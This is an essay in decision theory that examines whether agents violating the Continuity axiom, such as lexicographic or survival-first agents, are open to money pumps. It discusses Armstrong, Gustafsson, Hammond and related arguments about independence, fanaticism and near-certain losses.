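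In *Money pumping*, Armstrong stated this result only for agents that satisfy Continuity, but the proof never uses that condition. Continuity concerns how an agent ranks mixtures as their probabilities change, whereas the proof concerns only the agent's moves from one holding to the next. Like an agent with ordinary utilities, the survival-first agent can't return to its original holding by making only trades it prefers.

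### Independence II

Weak pumps are harder to rule out, because draws take place between the trades. An agent might accept a new ticket because it is better overall, and then, whichever way the draw goes, be willing to trade back to what the old ticket would have given it. To show that this can't happen, Armstrong used a principle he called Independence II. Under this principle, an agent that prefers ApC to BpD must also prefer A to B or C to D, so a ticket can be better overall only if it is better on at least one result of the draw.

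Armstrong derived this from the expected utility theorem, which requires all four axioms, but a shorter derivation doesn't use Continuity. Suppose the agent prefers neither A to B nor C to D.

1. By Completeness, the agent considers B at least as good as A, and D at least as good as C.
2. Mix B and A with C. By Independence, BpC is at least as good as ApC.
3. Mix D and C with B. By Independence again, BpD is at least as good as BpC.
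4. By Transitivity, BpD is at least as good as ApC.

So the agent doesn't prefer ApC to BpD. It can prefer ApC only if it also prefers A to B or C to D, which is Independence II.

This derivation uses Independence for weak preferences, by which if A is at least as good as B, then mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportions must leave the first mixture at least as good as the second. The version given at the start covers only strict preferences. It implies the weak version when combined with the other three axioms, but not without Continuity.

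For example, suppose someone wants above all to minimise their chance of getting water instead of tea or coffee. When two lotteries have the same nonzero chance of water, they prefer the one with the higher chance of tea. When there is no chance of water, they don't care whether they get tea or coffee. Their preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy the strict version of Independence. But they prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water, even though they are indifferent between tea and coffee.

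An exploiter could trade this person the tea ticket for the coffee ticket, wait for the flip, and then offer to swap any tea for coffee. The person would accept out of indifference. By Armstrong's definition this is a weak pump, although the exploiter profits only if the person would pay something for the first trade. An agent that violates Continuity is therefore safe only if it satisfies Independence for indifference as well as for strict preference. Armstrong's post and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* both state the axiom in a form that covers indifference. From here on, "Independence" means both versions.

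### Why no weak pump works

Suppose the agent holds BpD and trades it for ApC, which it prefers. By Independence II, it prefers A to B or C to D. If it prefers A to B and the draw gives A, the agent is better off than if it had kept BpD.

The exploiter now has to undo this gain. But the agent will trade A only for something at least as good as A, and by Transitivity anything at least as good as A is better than B. If A is itself a lottery with another draw to come, we can apply Independence II again. Since the agent's holding is better than what it would otherwise have had, it must also be better on at least one result of the next draw. After finitely many draws, the agent ends up strictly better off than if it had never traded on at least one sequence of results, so the trades are not a weak pump, which must leave the agent no better off on any sequence.

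The argument is more complicated if the agent has already accepted trades to which it was indifferent. Suppose it swaps a ticket that pays $10 on heads for one that pays $10 on tails. If the coin lands heads, the agent is $10 behind, and a later trade that it strictly prefers might only return it to where it started. But if the coin lands tails, it is $10 ahead. In general, if a trade to which the agent is indifferent left it behind on some results and ahead on none, the new ticket would be worse by Independence and the agent would have refused it. So the trade either makes no difference to the agent on any result or puts it ahead on at least one.

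Fees don't help the exploiter either. An agent that ends up with its original ticket less a penny on every sequence of results is worse off on all of them, but we have just seen that it must be better off on at least one.

To check this, suppose the survival-first agent holds the first of these tickets before a coin flip, and an exploiter offers it the second.

| | Heads | Tails | Overall chance of death |
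|---|---|---|---|
| Original ticket | 1% chance of death, otherwise $1,000 | Survival with $0 | 0.5% |
| New ticket | Survival with $0 | 0.8% chance of death, otherwise $5,000 | 0.4% |

The agent accepts, because the new ticket has a lower overall chance of death. If the coin lands tails, the agent will pay for the certain survival that its old ticket would have given it, so the exploiter can make money. But if the coin lands heads, the agent has certain survival instead of a 1 per cent chance of death, and no payment will persuade it to swap back. The exploiter can also charge for the original trade, but on heads the agent has still received something it values more than any amount of money.

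The proof assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same during trading. Armstrong said in the comments that an agent whose utilities change for no good reason is completely open to pumping. That is equally true of an agent that satisfies all four axioms, so it is no reason to worry about discontinuity in particular.

### Armstrong's addendum

Armstrong's post at first listed Continuity among the assumptions of both his results. After a discussion with the commenter MendelShmiedekamp, he added a note dropping that assumption, provided that Independence II replaces Independence as the axiom. The note explains why an agent that violates Independence is open to a weak pump even if it also violates Continuity. Independence II implies Independence, as we can see by letting C and D be the same lottery, so any agent that violates Independence also violates Independence II, and Armstrong's pump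 works on it.

The remaining case is an agent that satisfies ordinary Independence but violates Continuity. Armstrong had shown that such an agent would be safe if it also satisfied Independence II, but he had derived Independence II only from expected utility. In the comments he repeated that, even without Continuity, an agent that violates Independence can be weakly money-pumped, and added that the converse "may be false".

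Ordinary Independence also implies Independence II if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. The four-step derivation doesn't use expected utility. The two principles are therefore equivalent for such agents, and Armstrong's condition makes no difference. The post's opening claim, that people are vulnerable to money pumps only to the extent that they deviate from the axioms, is therefore correct but easy to misread, because an agent can violate Continuity to any degree without becoming vulnerable to either of Armstrong's two kinds of money pump.

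One commenter had already said that discontinuity alone doesn't make an agent pumpable, and thought this was trivially true because some goods are useful only together. The conclusion is right, but the example doesn't support it. If a left shoe is worthless without the right one, utility jumps when the second shoe arrives, but an agent with such a jump can still satisfy all four axioms, including continuity, as the debtor who needed $100 did.

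### Stochastic Leximin

Gustafsson uses money-pump arguments to defend all four axioms, but he accepts that an agent can violate Continuity without being open to a sure loss. He gives the rule Stochastic Leximin as an example and cites Kacper Kowalczyk's unpublished 2020 manuscript "Pumping Discontinuity". He states the result in a footnote without a proof, but the proof above covers it.

An agent that follows this rule first compares the chances of the worst possible outcome and prefers the lottery with the lower chance. If the chances are equal, it compares the chances of the second-worst outcome in the same way, and so on up. (Gustafsson's printed definition has "greater" where it needs "smaller". Taken literally, it would make the agent prefer the worst outcome for certain to the best.)

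Suppose the possible outcomes are $0, $50 and $100.

| Lottery | Chance of $0 | Chance of $50 | Chance of $100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 30% | 60% | $75 |
| Y | 10% | 20% | 70% | $80 |
| Z | 9% | 91% | 0% | $45.50 |

The agent prefers Y to X because the two have the same chance of $0 and Y has a lower chance of $50. It prefers Z to both because Z has the lowest chance of $0, even though Z pays much less on average and never pays $100.

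This violates Continuity in the pessimist form. The agent prefers $100 to $50 and $50 to $0, but it prefers a sure $50 to every gamble between $100 and $0. The other three axioms hold. Any two lotteries with finitely many outcomes are either identical or have a worst outcome on which their probabilities differ, so the agent can always compare them. Its ranking is transitive because it works like alphabetical order. Like other lexicographic agents, it satisfies Independence because mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change the worst outcome on which they differ, or which of them is less likely to give it.

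In Hausner's terms, the list for this agent has an entry for every outcome except the best. If the outcomes include every whole number of dollars from zero up, no finite list is long enough. This agent has a discontinuity at every step, whereas the person with the candy bars has only one, between death and everything else. It still can't be led to a sure loss, so the number of discontinuities doesn't matter either.

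### Agents that look ahead

Armstrong's proof is about an agent that considers each trade as it comes. Gustafsson's pumps are designed for agents that know the whole series of offers and reason backwards from the end, so the case for immunity should cover those agents too. Work by the economist Peter Hammond shows that it does.

*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) starts with an example from Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory. A car costs $2,134.56, or $2,228.41 with a radio, and the buyer is inclined to get the radio because the extra cost looks small next to the price of the car. But he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. If he orders the radio, he will have a foreseeable consequence to regret. Bad luck after a sensible gamble doesn't count as regrettable in this sense.

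Hammond calls preferences "prerational" if an agent that has them can get through every finite decision tree without such regret. A decision tree is a diagram of choices and chance events, with a consequence at the end of each branch. Hammond proves that when all the probabilities are known, preferences are prerational if and only if they satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Independence. When some probabilities are unknown, the preferences must also satisfy a version of Savage's sure-thing principle, which applies a similar requirement to uncertain events.

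Independence comes from comparing two decision trees. In the first, the agent chooses between ApC and BpC. In the second, the agent gets C with probability 1 − p and otherwise chooses between A and B. If the past doesn't affect what the agent should do from a given point on, it will choose in the second tree as it would between A and B alone. If only consequences matter, it should end up with the same lottery in both trees, because both make the same two lotteries available. So it prefers ApC to BpC exactly when it prefers A to B. Since p stays fixed throughout, the argument gives us Independence without Continuity.

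Hammond first proved a result of this kind in 1988. *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond's later summary, lists three axioms. The agent's behaviour must be defined in almost every finite decision tree, it must be the same in part of a tree as in the whole, and its results must make sense as a choice among the available lotteries. These axioms imply a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies Independence, but not expected utility. To get expected utility, Hammond adds the condition that behaviour is continuous as the probabilities change. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, explains that under this condition a small change in the odds can't abruptly make an acceptable option unacceptable.

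Hammond's 2022 paper shows with an example why the further condition is needed. An agent faces three possible consequences, a, b and c, and prefers whichever lottery has the lower chance of c. If those chances are equal, it prefers the lottery with the higher chance of a. The person in Alchian's example has these preferences, with a as two candy bars, b as one bar and c as death. No single utility function represents the preferences, but they are prerational. Hammond rules them out by adding continuity as a separate assumption, though he notes that they seem relevant to some arguments in ethics about competing claims.

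The "if" half of the theorem protects an agent with foresight from exploitation. At the last choice in a tree, the agent takes the best option available. By Independence, improving what happens at a later point never makes the whole lottery worse, so the best later choices also give the best lottery as judged from any earlier point. By backward induction, the agent carries out a plan at least as good as any other available. One available plan is to refuse every offer. A plan that led to a soured version of what refusing would have given the agent would be worse, so the agent never carries one out. It therefore satisfies Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability without needing resolute choice.

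*Beyond Scalar Rewards* reaches a similar conclusion about decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of situations and each choice affects where it goes next. If the agent compares lists lexicographically and discounts later rewards, there is always a fixed, non-random rule for what to do in each situation that is best from every starting point, just as there is for agents with ordinary utilities.

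Agents that maximise one thing subject to a limit on another can sometimes be exploited. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* attributes this to their violating Independence as well as Continuity. For example, suppose someone maximises their expected money as long as their chance of death is no more than 1 per cent. They would refuse $1,000 with a 2 per cent chance of death and stay safe with nothing. But they would accept a coin flip between that gamble and staying safe, because the overall chance of death is then only 1 per cent. An agent that puts survival first never reverses a preference after mixing like this, even though the limit can look like a relaxed version of the same priority.

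### A loss that is almost certain

The proof rules out a sure loss only after finitely many trades and draws. It relies on a sequence of results that leaves the agent ahead. Each further draw may make that sequence less likely, so with infinitely many draws its probability could fall to zero.

Even in a finite tree, the sequence on which the agent comes out ahead can be extremely unlikely. Suppose an agent that follows Stochastic Leximin has a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of paying $98, which otherwise pays $1,000,000. An exploiter offers $99 for it. The agent accepts because $98 is the worst outcome on which the two options differ, and a sure $99 has no chance of paying that little.

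This sale isn't a money pump in any of the senses above, because if the ticket had paid $98, the agent would have gained a dollar by selling it. But with a probability of 99.9999 per cent, the agent has given up $999,901, while the most the exploiter can lose is one dollar. Agents with the optimist form of discontinuity can also lose in this way, since they will pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of something better, as in Gustafsson's Lexi-Optimist Pump.

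## The view that discontinuous preferences are almost exploitable

Someone who sells a ticket for $99 when it will almost certainly pay $1,000,000 seems to have made a terrible mistake, even if they come out a dollar ahead in one unlikely outcome. Gustafsson thinks losses like this count against discontinuous preferences. He defends Completeness, Transitivity and Independence with arguments he considers compelling, but for Continuity he offers only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument". An exploiter can charge an agent with discontinuous preferences a fixed fee and make the risk of having to give anything in return as small as they like, but not zero.

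The pump for Completeness doesn't assume any of the other axioms, the argument for Transitivity assumes Completeness, and the argument for Independence assumes both. The argument for Continuity assumes all three, so it is about agents whose preferences violate only Continuity, and nobody can lead those agents to a sure loss.

### Narrowing the violations down to two

If an agent has a strict preference between the middle option, B, and the mixture ApC at every probability, it can violate Continuity only in the optimist or the pessimist form. Any other violation must involve indifference between B and ApC, or an inability to compare them, at some probability.

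Transitivity and Independence require the agent to prefer a higher chance of the better outcome, which rules out the violations that involve indifference. This argument does not work for an agent with a spike, which may prefer a 50 per cent chance of the better outcome to a 70 per cent chance.

Completeness rules out the remaining violations, in which the agent cannot compare B with some of the mixtures. This is the most disputed step. In the pump for Completeness, an agent that cannot compare two options passes up one of them and is later offered a soured version of it. The agent cannot compare the soured version with what it has now, so its preferences don't stop it from accepting. Critics reply that the agent can refuse to take anything worse than an option it has already passed up. Gustafsson replied to one such critic on the Effective Altruism Forum that an option the agent can no longer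 have shouldn't affect its choice. This reply relies on Decision-Tree Separability, which he defends separately. Someone who rejects that principle can therefore hold that it is rational to violate Continuity by being unable to compare some options, and the rest of the argument won't apply to them.

### The Lexi-Optimist Pump

Suppose A is the cure with no money, B is $1,000 without the cure, and C is neither. The patient who values a cure above any amount of money prefers ApC to B at every probability p above zero. Gustafsson uses three steps to get from this preference to a payment.

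1. The patient prefers $1,000 to nothing. By a principle called Unidimensional Continuity of Dispreference, we can make the worse option slightly better and the patient will still prefer the better one. If we add one dollar, the patient prefers $1,000 to $1, and $1 to nothing.
2. The patient prefers any chance of the cure, with no money, to $1,000. By Transitivity, they also prefer it to $1.
3. The patient starts with $1, and the exploiter offers to sell them a ticket for it that gives the cure with probability q. If the patient buys the ticket, they have a chance q of the cure and no money. If they refuse, they have $1 and no cure. By step 2, they buy the ticket, whatever q is.

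The exploiter gets a dollar for certain and has to supply the cure only with probability q. They can set q at one in a billion billion, and the patient will still pay the dollar.

The $1,000 keeps the price fixed, even though it is not part of the final offer. An agent with ordinary utilities also prefers some chance of a cure to none, but will pay less as the chance gets smaller. The patient prefers every chance of the cure to $1,000, and so will pay $1, or even $999, at every q.

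The argument needs the principle in step 1 only to make the loss a fee. An exploiter could instead first give B to the patient and then offer to swap it for ApC. The patient would then give up $1,000 and almost certainly get nothing.

### The Lexi-Pessimist Pump

The person who won't risk death for a second candy bar has the pessimist form of discontinuity. Let A be two bars, B one bar and C death. This person prefers B to ApC at every p below 1.

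1. They prefer two bars to one. By Unidimensional Continuity of Preference, the assumption that every preference has a price, they also prefer two bars less a crumb to one bar.
2. They prefer one bar to any gamble between two bars and death. By Transitivity, they prefer two bars less a crumb to any such gamble.
3. They start with a gamble that gives two bars with probability q and death otherwise. For a crumb, the exploiter offers to replace it with two bars for certain. By step 2, they accept at every q below 1.

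If q is very close to 1, this person would almost certainly have survived and eaten both bars anyway, so the exploiter gets the crumb and almost certainly changes nothing else. The exploiter could also get much more than a crumb. This person would give up a whole bar, and if they had 100 bars and always put survival first, they would give up 99.

The same agent can be vulnerable to both pumps. The patient who will pay for any chance of a cure would also pay to remove any risk of missing it. If they had $1,000 and a 99.9999 per cent chance of the cure, they would pay all $1,000 to make the cure certain.

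### The Principle of Limit Unexploitability

Neither pump violates the Principle of Unexploitability, because neither agent is certain to end up with a soured version of what they could have kept. The patient might get the cure, and the person with the candy bars might have died without the trade. Gustafsson therefore adds a requirement, the Principle of Limit Unexploitability.

As in the original principle, the agent knows what offers are coming and would end up with X by refusing them all. Let X⁻ be X made worse for certain, by a fixed amount, in a respect the agent cares about, and suppose the agent prefers X to X⁻. Under the principle, the agent must not follow another plan that would leave it with X⁻ with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

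The principle makes sense only as a claim about a whole series of offers. No single offer fits the phrase "arbitrarily likely", because every ticket has a definite chance of winning. Replacing the phrase with a fixed threshold would rule out good bets. If the principle prohibited paying a dollar whenever the chance of getting nothing for it was at least 99.9999 per cent, it would prohibit paying $1 for a one-in-a-million chance of $10,000,000, a ticket worth $10 on average. Instead, an agent violates the principle if it would accept the same fixed loss however unlikely it was to get anything in return. By contrast, an agent can violate the original principle in a single situation.

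Each of the two pumps also consists of a single offer. The argument for Continuity therefore doesn't need backward induction or Decision-Tree Separability, except to support the other three axioms. Resolute choice doesn't protect the agent, because there is no later choice to plan for.

But because there is only one offer, the agent takes whichever of two options it prefers. When the dean exploits the candidate with cyclic preferences, the candidate ends up with a post and less money, which is worse by their own preferences than keeping the same post for free. The patient who buys a ticket, however, gets the option they rank higher, and would still rank it higher after thinking through everything that could happen. We therefore need the new principle to criticise the patient's choice.

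Gustafsson says the new principle may not be as plausible a requirement of rationality as the original, but he still finds it compelling.

### Hammond's argument from continuous behaviour

In a footnote, Gustafsson says that his two pumps are similar in structure to an argument in Hammond's 1998 chapter on expected utility in the *Handbook of Utility Theory, Vol. I*. Hammond argues for Continuity from a condition on how an agent behaves in decision trees, without any exploiter.

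Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, states the condition for an infinite sequence of decision trees. The trees have the same choices, chance events and consequences, and differ only in their probabilities, which converge to those of a limit tree. If a choice is acceptable in every tree from some point in the sequence onwards, it must also be acceptable in the limit tree.

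Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and chooses between B and ApC. With the pessimist form of discontinuity, the agent chooses B when p is 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. When p is 1, the choice is between B and A, and the agent prefers A. Continuous behaviour would require B to remain acceptable when p is 1, so the agent's behaviour is not continuous.

We can turn this into a proof of the axiom. Since the agent prefers A to B, B is unacceptable when p is 1. If B were acceptable at probabilities arbitrarily close to 1, continuous behaviour would make it acceptable at 1 too. So B must be unacceptable at every p close enough to 1, which means that the agent prefers ApC to B at those probabilities, as Continuity requires. The same reasoning shows that the agent prefers B to ApC when p is close enough to 0, which is Continuity's other requirement.

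This proof lets a probability fall to zero. Hammond allows this in the paper on non-Archimedean probabilities by removing the branch that can no longer occur. The 1992 version requires every branch of the final tree to have some chance of occurring, but the patient who puts the cure first fails that version too. Suppose one ticket gives a 50 per cent chance of the cure and $1,000 otherwise, and another gives a slightly higher chance of the cure and nothing otherwise. The patient chooses the second ticket when its chance of the cure is 51 per cent, 50.1 per cent, 50.01 per cent and so on, but switches to the first when the chances are equal. Their behaviour can therefore change abruptly wherever two options give the same chance of the cure, as well as at certainty.

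The argument is only as strong as the case for continuous behaviour, and Hammond makes only modest claims for continuity. In 1992, he called it a "minor but necessary" addition to his other axioms. In the paper on non-Archimedean probabilities, he admits that the reason for avoiding discontinuities in one person's decisions is "not entirely clear", apart from analytical convenience and a feeling that continuity is natural. He gives a more definite reason in game theory, where the existence of an equilibrium can depend on players' behaviour changing continuously with their expectations. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (2026), he still adds continuity as a separate axiom and notes that dropping it would allow lexicographic preferences.

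The economist Kenneth Arrow also defended the axiom partly on grounds of convenience. In a 1966 passage that Uyanik and Khan quote, he called it a "harmless simplification" that is almost inevitable when we formalise a real problem. He knew that some people consider death incommensurably worse than missing out on a cent. But the fact that an axiom is a harmless simplification is no reason to call someone who violates it irrational. Gustafsson tries to supply a reason with his money pumps, by showing that an agent whose behaviour jumps will pay money as a result.

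### A thousand tickets

Suppose an agent values one good above any amount of money. A seller offers $1 tickets, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of winning the good. The agent buys 1,000 of them. The seller collects $1,000, and the chance that none wins is 0.999999 to the power of 1,000, or about 99.9 per cent.

The agent will very likely end up worse off, but this isn't a sure loss. For its $1,000, the agent gets just under a one-in-a-thousand chance of what it values most. If a ticket wins, the agent is better off, by its own standards, than if it had kept the money. It also prefers the whole series of purchases to walking away, so this is not a case where each trade looks good but the result looks bad.

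The seller can keep lowering the chance of winning, but every ticket the agent buys still gives it some chance of the supreme good. The agent would be paying for nothing only at the limit of this series of offers, where the chance is zero, and that is the only offer it would refuse.

An agent with ordinary utilities might value the good at $2 million and every dollar equally. A one-in-a-million chance of the good is then worth $2 to this agent, so it pays $1 too. It would also buy all 1,000 tickets and have the same 99.9 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and getting nothing. This agent satisfies all four axioms, so a high chance of loss can't be what is wrong with the lexicographic agent. People who insure their houses also pay every year for something they will probably never receive.

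The two agents behave differently when the seller reduces the chance of winning but still charges $1.

| Chance of winning | Value to the ordinary agent | Does the ordinary agent buy? | Does the lexicographic agent buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $2 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 2 million | $1 | Indifferent | Yes |
| 1 in 10 million | 20 cents | No | Yes |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.2 cents | No | Yes |

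A seller who knows this can make much more than $1,000. Suppose the first ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and each later ticket has half the chance of the one before. The ordinary agent buys the first ticket, is indifferent about the second and refuses the third, so it loses at most $2. The lexicographic agent keeps buying until it wins or runs out of money, even though its total chance of winning stays below two in a million however many tickets it buys.

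The seller can also make the sales profitable on average, provided that the good has some finite cost to them. If supplying the good would cost the seller $1 billion, a total chance of two in a million costs them $2,000 on average. If they start with a one-in-a-trillion ticket instead, the whole series costs them less than a cent on average.

A lexicographic agent will pay $1 for any chance of the good, however small. The more an ordinary agent values the good, the smaller the chances it will accept, but it always has a limit. For example, if it values the good at $2 trillion, it will pay $1 for a one-in-a-trillion chance but not for a one-in-ten-trillion chance.

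### Does this make the agent irrational?

The argument that the lexicographic agent is irrational starts with a ticket that has no chance of winning. Anyone who wants to keep their dollar would be irrational to buy it. A ticket with a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of winning is almost the same, because it will almost certainly lose too. So if it is irrational to pay a dollar for the first ticket, it seems at least close to irrational to pay a dollar for the second.

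But this inference makes its own continuity assumption, that a payment can't be perfectly rational at every chance above zero and irrational at exactly zero. The lexicographic agent's payment might be rational in one case and not the other, because at any chance above zero the ticket offers something the agent wants more than a dollar, and at zero it doesn't. Someone who doubts that preferences must be continuous in the probabilities has little reason to accept that rationality must be.

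The claim that the two tickets are almost the same has a related problem. Gustafsson counts two lotteries as similar if they are very likely to have the same final outcome. By that measure, a ticket with a tiny chance of winning is very similar to one with no chance. But the agent cares more about the difference between them than about any difference in money. We can't show that the agent is wrong by using a measure of similarity that ignores how much the agent values the outcomes.

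Continuity would also require something odd of the agent. *VNM expected utility theory*, a post on LessWrong, calls Continuity the theory's biggest shortcoming as a guide to how people should choose, although it also argues that the axiom isn't very limiting. On the harshest interpretation, someone who won't give up even a small chance of X to get Y instead of Z isn't allowed to prefer Y to Z. The post's example is a preference for green socks over red ones. If the patient won't give up any chance of a cure to get green socks, they would have to be indifferent to the colour of their socks. It is hard to see what is irrational about picking the green pair when the chance of a cure is the same either way.

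Unlike an ordinary agent with fixed, finite utilities, the lexicographic agent can lose all its money for a chance of the supreme good that the seller makes as small as they like. It is more vulnerable in this respect, and people who care about keeping their money have a good reason not to adopt such preferences. But the lexicographic agent cares about its money only when its chance of the supreme good is the same either way, so its own preferences don't give it this reason.

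### Infinite differences and fanaticism

Gustafsson considers the objection that the agent may prefer A to C by an infinite amount. In that case, even a tiny chance of getting A instead of C is worth more than any finite price, so paying isn't clearly irrational.

He replies that such an agent should then be willing to pay any finite amount for any increase, however small, in its chance of getting A. This seems fanatical to him, and he notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has called it the fanaticism problem. The patient would give up their home and all their savings to raise the chance of a cure from one in a billion to two in a billion. There would usually be another way to improve the chance slightly, so in practice they would never spend money on anything else.

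This is a useful test of whether someone's preferences involve infinite differences. People who say that no amount of money is worth as much as their health may change their minds when they see how much they would have to pay for a one-in-a-trillion chance of better health. They may then decide that the difference was very large but finite, in which case they satisfy Continuity. But someone who would still pay hasn't contradicted themselves.

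The charge of fanaticism also seems weaker against the pessimist. Someone who gives up a candy bar to avoid a small risk of death seems cautious rather than fanatical. If they would give up everything they enjoy to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk, they start to look as extreme as the patient, but that is because they would give up so much, and the Lexi-Pessimist Pump only requires the pessimist to give up a crumb.

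Agents that satisfy Continuity can also be fanatical. Suppose an agent satisfies all four axioms, but there is no upper limit to how much utility an outcome can have. Then for any price the agent can afford and any chance above zero, there is an outcome good enough that the agent will pay the price for that chance of it. If the chance is one in a trillion, for example, the outcome's value to the agent must be more than a trillion times what it would lose by paying. The lexicographic agent differs only in that a single good is enough at every chance. So if fanaticism is irrational, we have to reject unbounded utilities, which the four axioms allow, as well as discontinuous preferences.

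In another footnote, Gustafsson concedes that infinite differences may be exactly what could justify fanatical behaviour. He concludes that his argument for Continuity seems compelling if the agent's preferences include no rationally permitted infinite differences.

This concession removes most of the argument's force. In the lists that Hausner's theorem assigns to an agent that violates only Continuity, even a tiny chance of a difference in an earlier entry outweighs any difference in a later one, which is what it means for one difference to be infinitely larger than another. So every agent in the two pumps has infinite differences in its preferences, and the argument is compelling only if those differences are irrational. But if we had a reason to think that all infinite differences were irrational, that reason would establish Continuity without the pumps.

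Gustafsson could reply that rationality allows some infinite differences but not others. Perhaps it is rational to put survival above any number of candy bars, but not to put a second candy bar above any amount of money. The pumps would then count against someone who would spend their life savings on a one-in-a-billion chance of a candy bar, but not if the same chance were of survival. With this reply, we have to judge which goods could be worth infinitely more than others before we can say whether a discontinuous agent is irrational. The dean's pump requires no such judgement, because the candidate who will pay for a better post loses money whatever they value about the three jobs.

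## The view that a discontinuity is exploitable when it breaks Independence

The patient who puts a cure first and the person who won't risk death for a candy bar violate only Continuity. An agent whose preferences jump at one isolated probability also violates Independence, which is enough to let an exploiter lead it to a sure loss.

### A mixture that is better than both of its parts

In the spike example from the 2009 discussion of *Money pumping*, B is better than A, but a lottery between the two is better than B at certain isolated probabilities. The commenter who proposed it expected it to violate Continuity. Armstrong replied that it violates Independence, whether or not it also violates Continuity.

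To see why, we can think of B as a coin flip that gives B on heads and B on tails. If we replace the prize on heads with A, we get a coin flip between A and B. The agent prefers B to A, so Independence requires it to prefer the flip that gives B either way. Instead, it prefers the flip between A and B, which violates even the weaker version of Independence.

Suppose A is worth 8 to the agent, B is worth 10, and each dollar is worth 1. The agent values a lottery between A and B at its expected value, but adds 3 if the chances are exactly even. The even lottery is therefore worth 9 + 3 = 12, while a lottery with a 51 per cent chance of B and a 49 per cent chance of A is worth 9.02.

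Like the earlier agent that put a special value on an even chance of $100, this agent violates Continuity in the pessimist form. It prefers B to every mixture of A with the even mixture, because any further chance of A removes the bonus.

Another commenter thought the example might just describe diminishing returns. Someone may well prefer half a pizza and half a salad to a whole pizza or a whole salad, and this violates none of the axioms. But a coin flip between a pizza and a salad gives all of one and none of the other, so diminishing returns can't explain why someone would prefer the flip to either one for certain.

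### Trading B away and buying it back

Suppose the agent has B, and an exploiter offers to replace it with the even mixture for $1. Assume the agent still gets the bonus when a fee lowers both prizes by the same amount. The mixture minus the $1 fee is then worth 11, so the agent accepts.

The exploiter flips the coin. If the agent gets B, it is back where it started, but $1 poorer. If it gets A, the exploiter offers B in exchange for A and another $1. B less $2 is worth 8 and A less $1 is worth 7, so the agent accepts again. Either way, the agent ends up with B and has lost $1 or $2. The exploiter took B at the start and returned it at the end, so it gains exactly what the agent lost.

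This pump works on a myopic agent, which treats each offer as if it were the last. It also works on a naive agent, which chooses the best available plan without considering whether it will follow through. The naive agent plans to buy the mixture and keep whatever it gets from the coin toss, but changes its mind if it gets A. Elga and Gustafsson give a general pump of this form for both kinds of agent.

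The pump is weak in Armstrong's terms, because a coin is flipped between the trades. But the agent begins and ends with B for certain, so the exploiter can repeat the pump just by flipping the coin again. The agent loses $1.50 a round on average, as long as its preferences stay the same when it gets poorer.

In Armstrong's general version, the agent trades back after the draw whatever the result. This pump is not strict, because if the coin has given the agent B, it is indifferent to trading B for B. The exploiter can make the pump strict by adding ten cents to what the agent receives in that case. The agent then strictly prefers every trade, and it ends up either 90 cents or $2 poorer.

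An agent that knows about both offers in advance can avoid the money pump. It foresees that it would swap A for B, so buying the mixture would leave it with B less $1 or B less $2. If the bonus applies only to a chance of getting A or B, and not to a coin flip that just determines the fee, this is worth 8.5 on average. The agent therefore keeps B, which is worth 10. Armstrong noted that agents who violate Independence can look ahead in this way and act as if they satisfied it.

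### Paying to avoid a free offer

Gustafsson's Independence Money Pump works because the agent looks ahead. The agent starts with the even mixture and knows that two offers are coming. Before the coin flip, it can pay $1 to keep the mixture and end the trading. If it doesn't pay and the coin gives it A, the exploiter will offer a free swap of A for B.

| Plan | If the coin gives A | If the coin gives B | Value before the flip |
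|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | A | B | 12 |
| Pay $1 now | A less $1 | B less $1 | 11 |
| Refuse to pay, then swap A for B | B | B | 10 |

The agent would like to refuse both offers, but it knows that it would accept the second, because once it had A, it would prefer B. Refusing to pay would therefore leave it with B for certain, which is worth 10, so it pays $1 for something worth 11. It has bought the mixture it already had, and however the coin lands, it is $1 worse off than if it had refused both offers.

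The trading ends once the agent pays, as in the Upfront Money Pump, so the argument needs no stronger assumption about foresight than that pump does. It also doesn't assume Completeness, Transitivity or Continuity, only that the agent prefers B to A, prefers the mixture to B, and would pay something to have the mixture instead of B.

The last condition is why we had to assume that the agent still gives the bonus after paying a fee. Suppose it gives the bonus only to a flip between A and B with no money missing. The mixture less a cent is then worth 8.99, so the agent won't pay even a cent to keep the mixture. Like the scarf owner, it avoids the pump because it won't pay for what it prefers. But if the agent is myopic, the exploiter can let it trade B for the mixture for free and charge $1 only if it gets A and wants B back. The agent then loses $1 half the time and never gains anything.

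A downward spike is just as exploitable. Suppose the even mixture is worth 6 instead of 12, and the agent has A. The exploiter says it will flip a coin and, on tails, offer B in exchange for A. The agent would accept the offer, so the flip amounts to the even mixture, worth 6. It would rather pay $1 now to avoid the flip and keep A, which leaves it with 7, even though the flip could only have led to an offer of something better.

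Elga and Gustafsson's argument about ambiguity has the same structure. Like the agent in their argument, the agent with the upward spike foresees that it will lose its present preference whatever it learns. It now prefers the mixture to B. If it learns that the coin gives A, it will prefer B, and if it learns that the coin gives B, the two options will be the same.

The economist Green had already studied this kind of exploitation in *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*. He considers people who are offered new lotteries as their uncertainty is gradually resolved, and examines what their preferences must be like if these offers can never leave them with a plainly worse distribution of wealth. He relates the answer to Independence and to quasi-convexity, the condition that a mixture is never better than both of its parts. The agent with the upward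 spike violates both conditions.

### A premium on certainty

An agent's preferences may also jump at certainty. Economists have long suggested that people like or dislike gambling itself, apart from what they might win. In *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004) model this by giving each outcome two values, one for when the agent is certain to get it and one for when it is a possible prize in a gamble. The agent compares gambles by expected utility, so it satisfies Independence as long as no sure thing is involved. But the value of an option jumps when the probability of one outcome reaches 1.

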